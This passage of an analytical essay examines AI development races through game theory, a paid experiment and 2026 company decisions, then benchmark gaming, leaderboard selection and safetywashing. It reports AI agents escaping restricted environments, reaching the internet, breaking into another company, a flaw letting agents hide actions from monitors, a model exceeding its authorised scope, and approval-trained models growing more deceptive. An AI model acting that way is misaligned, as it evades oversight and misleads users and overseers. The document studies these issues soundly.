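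After the second step, racing is still a weakly dominant strategy. A state gets 3 from either choice if its rival holds back, and it gets 1 instead of 0 by racing if its rival races, so racing is never worse and sometimes better. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing stops being dominant at this step, which is true only of strict dominance. The case for restraint depends on the third step, which assumes that states can make agreements work. A reader who doubts that verification is possible can accept the first two steps and still conclude that a state should race.

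The dispute is about whether a state that could race unopposed would prefer that nobody raced. The answer depends partly on where the danger comes from. In the model of Armstrong and his colleagues, it comes from having a close rival, so a team with a large enough lead can be completely safe and still win, and racing alone looks attractive. If fast development is dangerous even without a rival, the unopposed racer faces that danger too. Advocates of racing must believe that the danger comes from rivalry, or at least believe strongly that winning would be worth the danger.

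It is also uncertain whether a state is worse off when both states race or when only its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that human extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival. A state that believed this, and thought a two-sided race likely enough to end in extinction, should hold back even if its rival were certain to race. They take no position on what a state should do if it faced such a rival, and they consider that certainty unrealistic because a state's own decision to race makes its rival more likely to do the same.

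The models suggest that how to classify a race between companies depends on the circumstances. A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when two evenly matched firms can fully see each other's progress, racing is either what both prefer or a coordination failure. Racing becomes a social dilemma when the firms can hide their progress for long enough.

### Competition that raises safety spending

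Competition can also make companies spend more on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one company that provides a language model and several firms that build it into their own products. A travel agency, for instance, might use the model in a customer service chatbot. If the chatbot gives wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses customers' trust or pays a penalty. Both the provider and the agency can reduce such errors by paying for more safety training.

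Tsoy finds that the agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from other agencies. In his formulas, when two agencies offer moderately similar services, a small reduction in one agency's accident costs is worth one-third more to that agency than to the industry as a whole.

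The same motive, taking business from rivals, speeds up the race in Gan's model, where a lab wins customers by arriving early and a catastrophe destroys its rivals' profits as well as its own. In Tsoy's model, agencies win customers by having fewer accidents, and each pays for the accidents its own product causes. His model covers only ordinary errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophic risks. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of harm.

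Even for ordinary errors, more competition does not always mean more safety. As the number of agencies grows, each earns less and has less reason to invest in safety. The provider may also spend too little, since its safety training helps every agency but its fees capture only part of the benefit. The agencies would collectively pay more for a safer model, but they don't because each negotiates its fee separately.

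It matters less which company in the chain is legally responsible. If a regulator moved part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, the provider would raise its fees to cover the cost, and total investment in safety would stay the same. The result does require that someone in the chain pays when an accident happens. A travel agency has good reason to pay for a chatbot that gives sound advice about refunds, but much less reason to pay for tests of whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon.

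## Evidence on whether AI developers race

The models of development races rest on assumptions about how competitors behave. Those assumptions can be tested against experiments in which researchers paid people to play a simplified AI race, and against AI companies' public decisions in 2026 to change policies, pause training and delay models.

### People playing an AI race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* in July 2026, using data they collected between June 2024 and July 2025. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. Their average age was 28, and 44 per cent were South African.

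Each participant ran one of two companies competing for "technological supremacy". In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. Safe development moved a company forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also paid more in each round, up to 2.4 units against a safe rival, who then earned 0.6. The race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

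Only winners risked losing their earnings from the race. A winner's chance of losing them all was the share of rounds in which she was unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on her group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, someone who won after being unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing them.

The table gives a player's expected earnings if both players follow one policy throughout.

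| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

The game is more like a social dilemma than the table suggests, because each player has a reason to take a small lead. If players had to choose one policy for the whole race, the two riskier versions would be stag hunts, because safe play would be the best response to safe play. But players could change their choice every round, and a lead of half a step was enough to win the whole prize. Suppose the rival is always safe and the maximum risk is 90 per cent. A player who is unsafe once in nine rounds finishes ahead and runs only a 10 per cent risk of losing everything, so she can expect about 99 units, compared with 59 if she is always safe too.

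After the first round, participants chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that participants would choose unsafe development less often at 90 than at 60 per cent, but found no difference. They added the 10 per cent group after the first results surprised them.

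Attitudes to risk did not explain the choices either. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70. People who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to act unsafely in the race.

The best predictor was the rival's last move. Among participants who had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe. Odds that much higher would turn a 50 per cent chance into one of about 65 per cent. But some pairs may have been less careful than others throughout, which would make each player's choices predict the other's even if neither was reacting. When Fernández Domingos and Han ran the type of analysis they had planned in advance, which allows for differences between pairs, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result fell just short of statistical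 significance.

The evidence for the claim in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker still. In one of the two fullest analyses, when both players had just been safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead. In the other, they were about a fifth lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Among participants who had just been unsafe, leaders were estimated to be slightly more likely to be unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they did not plan the analyses of position and of the rival's moves in advance, and that these analyses show associations, not causes.

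### What the game can show about companies

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition made people act less safely than they would have alone. It also leaves out the harm to others that is central to several of the formal models, because a setback cost the winner her own earnings and did not affect the loser. The players were anonymous, could not talk to each other and risked a few pounds, whereas a company's managers can telephone a rival and are accountable to staff, customers and courts.

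The experiment does suggest that a race can occur without reckless people. Participants who preferred a guaranteed 28 units to any gamble were about as likely to act unsafely as those who preferred the coin toss. This supports the idea that new managers at A and B would behave much like the old ones, though managers of AI companies are not a random sample of the public.

Reacting to a rival can also favour safety. Fernández Domingos and Han built a computer model of the game with four strategies. Two always make the same move, and the other two copy the rival's last move but have different opening moves. When the maximum risk was 90 per cent, the most successful strategy was to start safe and then copy. Two players using it stay safe for the whole race. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model sustain pacing in a similar way.

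In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks over several rounds, in which the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Competition between developers or states tied for the highest average severity rating, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts estimated a 16.6 per cent chance that, if organisations took no further precautions, such competition would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or over 100 billion dollars in losses. These opinions about what may happen do not show how companies have behaved.

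### Four explanations for restraint

A company that slows down may be responding to its rivals, possible harm to itself, public opinion or a breach of its security, and each of these explanations leads to different predictions.

| Main cause | What the company would probably do |
|---|---|
| Competition | Slow down when it is well ahead or when rivals slow down too, and speed up when a rival draws level |
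| Fear of its own losses | Slow down when an accident could cost it customers, lawsuits or its own technology, whatever rivals do |
| Public pressure | Act after bad publicity or before an important public event, and prefer measures that people will notice |
| Security failure | Stop after a breach and start again once engineers have repaired the fault |

The last cause can combine with the others. A breach stops a company only if somebody decides that it matters, and they may decide this because of lawsuits, headlines or concern for the people affected.

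### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. In it, Anthropic promised to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of ability, for instance in biology that could help someone make a weapon. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, this rested on a promise to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

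In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that pledge and gave "a collective action problem" as the reason. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

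An appendix sets out when Anthropic will delay a "highly capable" model, defined roughly as one that could fit two years of recent AI progress into one:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs.
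- If one competitor introduces a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, it will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

The appendix contains no promise to delay when a close competitor has weak safeguards. In the example of A and B, Anthropic has promised to test if B tests, but has not committed to anything if B releases. It is behaving like a player in a stag hunt, who cooperates if the other player does, rather than one in a prisoner's dilemma, who defects either way.

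Anthropic's executives also attributed the change to competition. Futurism quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

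But competition is only part of the explanation. Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons when it announced the new policy. First, it could not always tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these results did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they end. Second, governments had been slow to act on AI safety in an "anti-regulatory political climate". Third, some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for any single company to put in place. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had concluded in a report that protection against the most capable state hackers was not yet possible and would probably need government help.

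Anthropic also conceded that no developer had yet paused while its rivals carried on. It had introduced its existing safeguards alone and at reasonable cost, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed with broadly similar policies within months of its first one. The revision responded to competition that Anthropic expected, so it is better evidence of what its leaders feared than of how much Anthropic would have lost by pausing.

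Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defends the revision in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He says earlier versions always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. If he is right, the old pledge was never as unconditional as many people assumed, and the February change was smaller than it looked.

A law that bound every developer would help show why Anthropic dropped its firm pledge to pause. If competition was the main reason, Anthropic should then be willing to restore the pledge, but it would still resist if the main reason was that nobody can tell when a model has crossed a threshold.

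In April, Anthropic softened the condition about a significant lead by adding that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. It described the April changes as mostly clarifications. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps both the condition and the addition. The addition allows a pause without requiring one, so it leaves the decision to managers who will face competitive pressure.

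### Calls to slow down together

In July 2026, AI company employees wrote a letter asking developers to coordinate their pace, and Amodei made the same request in an essay in September. According to the news agency ANI, Amodei proposed industry coordination and global cooperation, and committed Anthropic to accepting outside evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the aim and promised that OpenAI would make the same commitment on evaluators.

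These appeals for a joint slowdown suggest that people inside the industry would prefer a slower pace than the one their separate choices produce. The appeals don't show whether developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because developers could make them in either case. In a prisoner's dilemma they would want a binding agreement, and in a stag hunt they would want reassurance that others will slow down too.

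Motives are also hard to infer from what companies say. A company that has fallen behind gains if the leader slows down, and a leader may gain from rules that make it harder for newcomers to catch up. Researchers' warnings about systems that improve themselves had also increased public pressure by September. A company would best show its sincerity by accepting terms that burden it more than its rivals. Altman's promise to match Anthropic is a small step, because evaluators are a light burden compared with a delay.

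### OpenAI's pause and its shelved model

Around 20 September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. The pause also stopped OpenAI's internal use of those models, which interrupted research.

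OpenAI used the time to test its defences by having teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, blocked internet access and then restarted.

This sequence best fits a response to a security failure. The pause began after a breach and ended after repairs, although rivals kept working throughout. If speed had always been the dominant strategy, OpenAI would have kept training while it patched its systems. Fear of its own losses probably also influenced the decision to pause. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Any of them might have had grounds for complaint, and a July break-in by OpenAI's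 agents at the AI company Hugging Face had already attracted public attention.

Competition may still explain why the pause was so short. An eleven-day delay would matter little in a race where the leaders are months apart. The Straits Times also reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

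OpenAI's records could show whether it restarted because its engineers were satisfied or because its managers had set a date. It would help to know which repairs OpenAI considered essential on 20 September and whether all were complete by 1 October. A later breach of similar seriousness that few outsiders knew about would better test how much public attention had mattered.

Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI's fear of its own losses is a good explanation for the decision. A model that exceeds its instructions inside a customer's systems could harm the customer, and OpenAI would lose business and perhaps face a lawsuit. The travel agencies in Tsoy's model invest in safety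 for a similar reason.

The shelved release shows that OpenAI would give up sales to avoid some risks. It is weaker evidence about the development race, because a company can withhold a model from customers and still use it to build the next one. Fudenberg and Koh analyze this possibility in their work on hidden capabilities. To judge the decision, we would need to know how OpenAI used the model internally and whether it would have changed its mind if a rival had released something better in October.

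### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic's decision to delay the main training of its next model until January 2027 is harder to explain with a simple racing account, because it did not follow a known breach. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reported the decision on 30 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage of Amodei's essay in which he writes that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it.

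*Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, reports that Anthropic moved more staff to safety and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. According to the article, the company also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model, suspended the public release of new ones, and introduced a 14-day wait before using any new frontier model to help build a successor.

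Amodei himself recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted less than a quarter of that. UNN attributes the difference to pressure from investors, who want new models quickly so that Anthropic does not fall behind. This is the clearest sign of competition in the episode, but a cautious start is another possible explanation, because Amodei said that Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time.

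Fear of theft may explain much of the six-week delay. If a model were stolen, Anthropic would lose its investment and a rival would gain the result, so better security can be worthwhile even for a company that cares only about winning. Public pressure may also have contributed. Anthropic had listed its shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange earlier in November, and METR had begun evaluating its models and safety practices. But the listing could have made a delay either more or less likely, because it exposed Anthropic both to more scrutiny and to shareholders who wanted growth, and the share price had recently fallen below its initial level.

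The delay still fits some models of racing. In Armstrong and his colleagues' model, a team that is ahead can use its lead to take more safety precautions and still win. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic was two or three months ahead in November, it could lose six weeks and stay ahead. If it was level with OpenAI, the delay was a sacrifice that the conditions in its own policy did not clearly require.

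The danger from Chinese competitors is also uncertain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear determined to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). American companies that hurry because they expect such a race could help to start one, much as Merton's depositors ruined a sound bank by rushing to withdraw their money because they expected it to fail.

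Almost everything known about these decisions comes from the companies themselves. They have good reason to publicise a pause and little reason to publicise a test they skipped, so the public record probably makes them look more careful than they are. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. They add that most risk management remains voluntary and that evidence on how well voluntary measures work is limited.

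January 2027 should provide a better test. According to UNN, Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. If the work is unfinished and a rival has pulled ahead, an extension would be strong evidence that Anthropic's restraint does not depend on having a lead. If Anthropic starts training anyway, competition would be the more likely explanation, provided outside evaluators can confirm that the work was unfinished.

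## Benchmarks, user approval and safety checks as targets

Outside evaluators need tests that measure safety to tell whether a developer has finished its safety work. Buyers also rely on test scores to choose between models, and developers know this. A developer can raise its score by building a better model, but there are often easier ways to raise it.

### Goodhart's law and goal displacement

In the 1970s the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it to control something. This is Goodhart's law, which most people know in a shorter form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

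Suppose a council uses the number of library loans to estimate how much people read. This works well until the council ties the library's budget to that number. The librarians then ask borrowers to renew their books weekly instead of monthly, and loans rise although nobody reads more.

Goodhart's law concerns the measure, which no longer tracks reading, while Merton's goal displacement concerns what people value. Either can occur without the other. If the librarians know the loan count has become useless and inflate it only to keep the library open, they have not displaced their goal. A librarian in another town might have displaced hers because she cares only about loans, even though loans there still track reading.

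Reminding staff what a library is for might help the librarian who cares only about loans, but it would not help the librarians who chase loans because they need the money, since they never forgot. An AI developer that chases a benchmark score because its customers look at it is in the same position as the librarians who need the money.

### Picking the best of many scores

A score can be misleading even if nobody cheats. Suppose a company has ten versions of a chatbot, each with a true rating of 1,200. A leaderboard estimates each rating from a limited number of votes, so the scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 1,215 on average. If the company publishes only that one, its chatbot will look about 15 points better, on average, than an equally good rival that was tested once.

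In practice the versions also differ in quality. The last two columns of the table assume that their true ratings vary around 1,200 with a standard deviation of 10 as well.

| Versions tested | Published score if versions are equally good | Published score if versions differ | True rating of the chosen version if versions differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 1,206 | 1,208 | 1,204 |
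| 10 | 1,215 | 1,222 | 1,211 |
| 27 | 1,220 | 1,228 | 1,214 |

When the versions differ in quality, about half of the apparent gain is real. Testing many versions therefore helps the company find a better chatbot, but also makes that chatbot look better than it is. If the leaderboard collects as many votes after the release as before it, and counts them all equally, the exaggeration falls by half.

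### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into ratings that account for each opponent's strength. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers, and argued that the Arena's rules favoured a few large companies.

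Some developers could test many versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. They found none from academic laboratories.

To see how much this helped, they submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four models from other developers between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

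Large companies also received more data. Each contest gives the developer a real user's prompt. Google received an estimated 19.2 per cent of all the data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while the 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7 per cent between them. The prompts are useful because some recur. Of those from December 2024, 7.3 per cent appeared again word for word in January.

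Singh and colleagues then trained three copies of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the Arena. The copy with no Arena data beat a standard opponent in 23.5 per cent of contests on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena prompts. When Arena data made up 70 per cent of the training data, the win rate rose to 49.9 per cent. But the model did not become more knowledgeable, as its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slipped from 66.5 to 65.9 per cent.

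Many of the study's researchers work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. LMArena disputed much of the study in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as its systems could handle, and that Cohere itself had tested nine models before release. It also said that ArenaHard uses only 500 prompts and an AI judge, so a gain there would not necessarily carry over to the Arena.

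The sharpest disagreement is about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives the gain as about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena replied that such figures depend on how much variation the researchers chose to include in the simulation. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. Both sides have a stake in the answer, but LMArena is probably right that the larger figures are weak evidence about the real Arena.

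LMArena also noted that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. The margins were about 20 points either way, so chance could easily produce a gap of 17. But this does not answer the criticism, since a company that publishes the best of many scores is taking advantage of chance. A boost of 11 points can also change the ranking, since four models can fit into a gap of 17.

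LMArena had said that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, answered that this still encourages companies to submit dozens of versions, and that the unpublished scores would have helped outsiders judge how well each company builds models. LMArena later promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes. This should remove most of the advantage gained from luck, but developers would still have unequal access to data.

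This inequality did not require bad motives. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and the best models often come from the largest companies. Private testing looks more like a social dilemma among developers. If one company tests 27 versions, it moves up the ranking, but if they all do, much of the advantage cancels out and each has still paid for the extra tests. However, the companies also use the tests to choose between their models, so the evidence does not show that they would prefer a limit on them. Buyers have a clearer complaint because they rely on the scores.

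Even accurate vote counts would measure only what voters like. 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* describes the confusion in April 2025 when Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on the leaderboard, although users found it worse than some models ranked below it. The reason may have been that Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality". *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such leaderboards measure how well a model's answers persuade typical users, not how well it performs in long tasks with real consequences. "Persuade" may be too strong, since people can often recognise a good answer to a simple question. The criticism is more convincing for long or specialised answers that voters have no time to check.

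### Two coding benchmarks

Benchmarks with right and wrong answers avoid this problem but have others. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, contains 500 real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the bug and the project's code, and must write a fix without seeing the tests that will check it. It solves the problem only if every test passes.

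OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. One accepted a repair only if it contained a function called "get_annotation", a name that a programmer would have had to guess. Other tests checked whether the repair also fixed faults that the description left out.

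The 59.4 per cent applies only to problems that o3 found difficult, and amounts to about 82 faulty problems out of 500. If those 82 were impossible, a model could score at most about 84 per cent without cheating. The best published score had already reached 80.9 per cent, so the benchmark could measure little further improvement.

Models could also have seen the answers in training, because the problems and their solutions are public and developers train on public code. OpenAI used one of its models to test what three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorised. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions. Google's model reproduced one fix when given only the problem's identification number. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, now labels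 the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. Within eight months, the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent. OpenAI then audited this benchmark and published the results in July 2026 as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. Teams of five engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

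A model that passes 80.3 per cent of 731 tasks fails 144. Even if every failure was on a broken task, the model must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the agents and researcher rejected. Some of those tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass. Broken tasks can therefore raise or lower a score, so adding a fixed number of points cannot correct for them.

OpenAI does not explain why its competitors went on reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, but they may have done so because buyers can compare models only if developers publish results on the same test. A developer that dropped the benchmark while others kept it might have seemed to be hiding a poor score, and its result on an unfamiliar test would have meant little. Every developer could therefore have preferred a better test and still kept using the old one. If so, this was a coordination failure, and OpenAI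 helped to end it by publicly dropping the benchmark and naming a replacement.

Competitors may also not have known how bad the problems were, because checking a benchmark is expensive and the whole industry benefits when one company pays for it. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* says that developers were changing benchmarks as their models approached the ceiling of the older ones. They may have dropped the test when it stopped helping their marketing. Emails or meeting minutes about which scores to publish would show which reason mattered most.

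The move also shows the limits of agreement. Developers can all settle on the same test and still settle on a bad one.

### Models trained to win approval

A developer can also train a model directly on whether people approve of what it writes. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what this does to honesty. They took their title from *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about competition that makes people sacrifice what they value. They used two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The sales version of the experiment worked as follows:

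1. The model read a real product description from Amazon and wrote competing sales pitches.
2. Twenty simulated customers compared the pitches. Each was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini playing a person with a particular biography.
3. El and Zou trained the model to write more like the pitch that most customers preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments.
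4. The trained model competed against its original self on 1,024 new products, while GPT-4o checked each pitch for false or misleading claims.

El and Zou repeated this with political candidates and simulated voters, and with news articles and simulated social media users. They had instructed the models to stay truthful. The table gives the results for text feedback. Its last two columns show the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged for misrepresentation (in sales) or disinformation (in the other two tasks).

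| Task and model | Contests won after training | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the table's six rows. In one sales pitch, the trained model invented a silicone watch case, although the description did not mention silicone. In a post about a bombing in Pakistan, it raised the death toll from 78 to 80. The training also increased populist language in the election messages and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the social media posts.

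The rises look larger in relative terms. El and Zou report that Qwen's disinformation on social media increased by 188.6 per cent, from about 17 messages to 49 out of 1,024. Llama's 14 per cent increase in sales deception is about three extra pitches. That 14 per cent appears in the paper's summary beside a 6.3 per cent gain in sales, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that gained 6.3 points increased deception by only 5.7 per cent.

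In the last row, Llama won more contests while its disinformation fell by more than a quarter, so training for approval does not always make a model less truthful. The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, populism and misrepresentation in sales still rose, but on average, disinformation in elections did not change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

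El and Zou tested one part of the simulation on real people. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent), close to the simulated result, so the gain in persuasiveness carried over to people, at least for sales. The test did not show that people preferred the false claims, because the trained model's descriptions could also have been clearer or livelier.

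Real customers can punish a lie in ways the simulated ones could not, such as by returning a watch whose case turns out to be plastic, writing a bad review or choosing another shop next time. El and Zou acknowledge that people may check claims against what they already know, which might reduce the deception. Their simulation is more realistic for one-off purchases and for claims customers never verify, such as how long a battery will last after three years.

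The experiment also covers only one step of a race to the bottom, because the trained model competed mainly against the untrained version. If every seller trained its model the same way, the gains in sales would largely cancel out while the extra false claims remained. Sellers who dislike lying, or who fear lawsuits and lost trust, would then face a social dilemma. El and Zou did not test this, and some sellers might not mind the result. The case for an externality is stronger, since false claims help the seller and harm the customers they mislead.

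A single company can sometimes block such training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on election messages through OpenAI's service, it rejected the job. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media. Campaigns can still use open models such as Qwen and Llama, so OpenAI's restriction may mostly change which model they use.

### When a safety test becomes a ritual

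Safety tests can lose their meaning too. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether popular safety benchmarks measured anything other than general ability. They gave each of 26 chat models an ability score based on 12 ordinary benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, and calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking by ability. A correlation of 100 per cent would mean that the rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

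| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |

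For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance exams, correlate at 81.5 per cent. A developer could therefore improve its ETHICS score by training a larger model and present the improvement as progress in safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing", and they stress that it need not be deliberate. They criticise Google DeepMind, for example, for reporting one part of a bias benchmark as a safety result, although the benchmark's creators had included that part only for comparison.

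A score with a high correlation can still be useful, because a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users, whatever caused the improvement. But the score cannot show that the developer's safety work caused it. A test that produced random numbers would have a low correlation, so a low correlation does not prove that a benchmark is good.

These results come from models now more than two years old, but by 2026 developers were describing similar problems in their own risk decisions, such as Anthropic's inconclusive biology tests. In its July audit, OpenAI warned that flawed evaluations can misrepresent "safety cases", a developer's arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

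A test that rejects correct answers makes a model look less capable than it is. This hurts the developer when the results are used for marketing. But if the test checks whether a model could help someone break into a bank's computers, the same flaw could make a dangerous model look harmless, and a developer eager to release the model would have little reason to look for the flaw.

A safety test has become a ritual when no result would change what the company does. Suppose Company A always runs its safety tests in the last week before a release it has already announced. If its managers cannot name a score that would make them delay, they are running the tests for their own sake or for appearances, rather than for their original purpose. An investigator would need this kind of evidence about decisions to show goal displacement. A flawed benchmark is not enough, because a company might publish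 a weak test and base its decisions on better ones.

### What an imperfect test can still reveal

Even a weak safety test can be useful if people treat a failure as strong evidence and a pass as weak evidence. Imagine 100 new models, of which 10 are dangerous. A test catches 3 of the dangerous ones and never raises a false alarm. If a model fails, its developer knows it is dangerous. But a pass lowers the chance of danger only from 10 per cent to about 7 per cent, because 7 of the 97 models that pass are dangerous. The test is worth running for the three it catches, and does harm only if managers treat a pass as proof of safety and drop other precautions.

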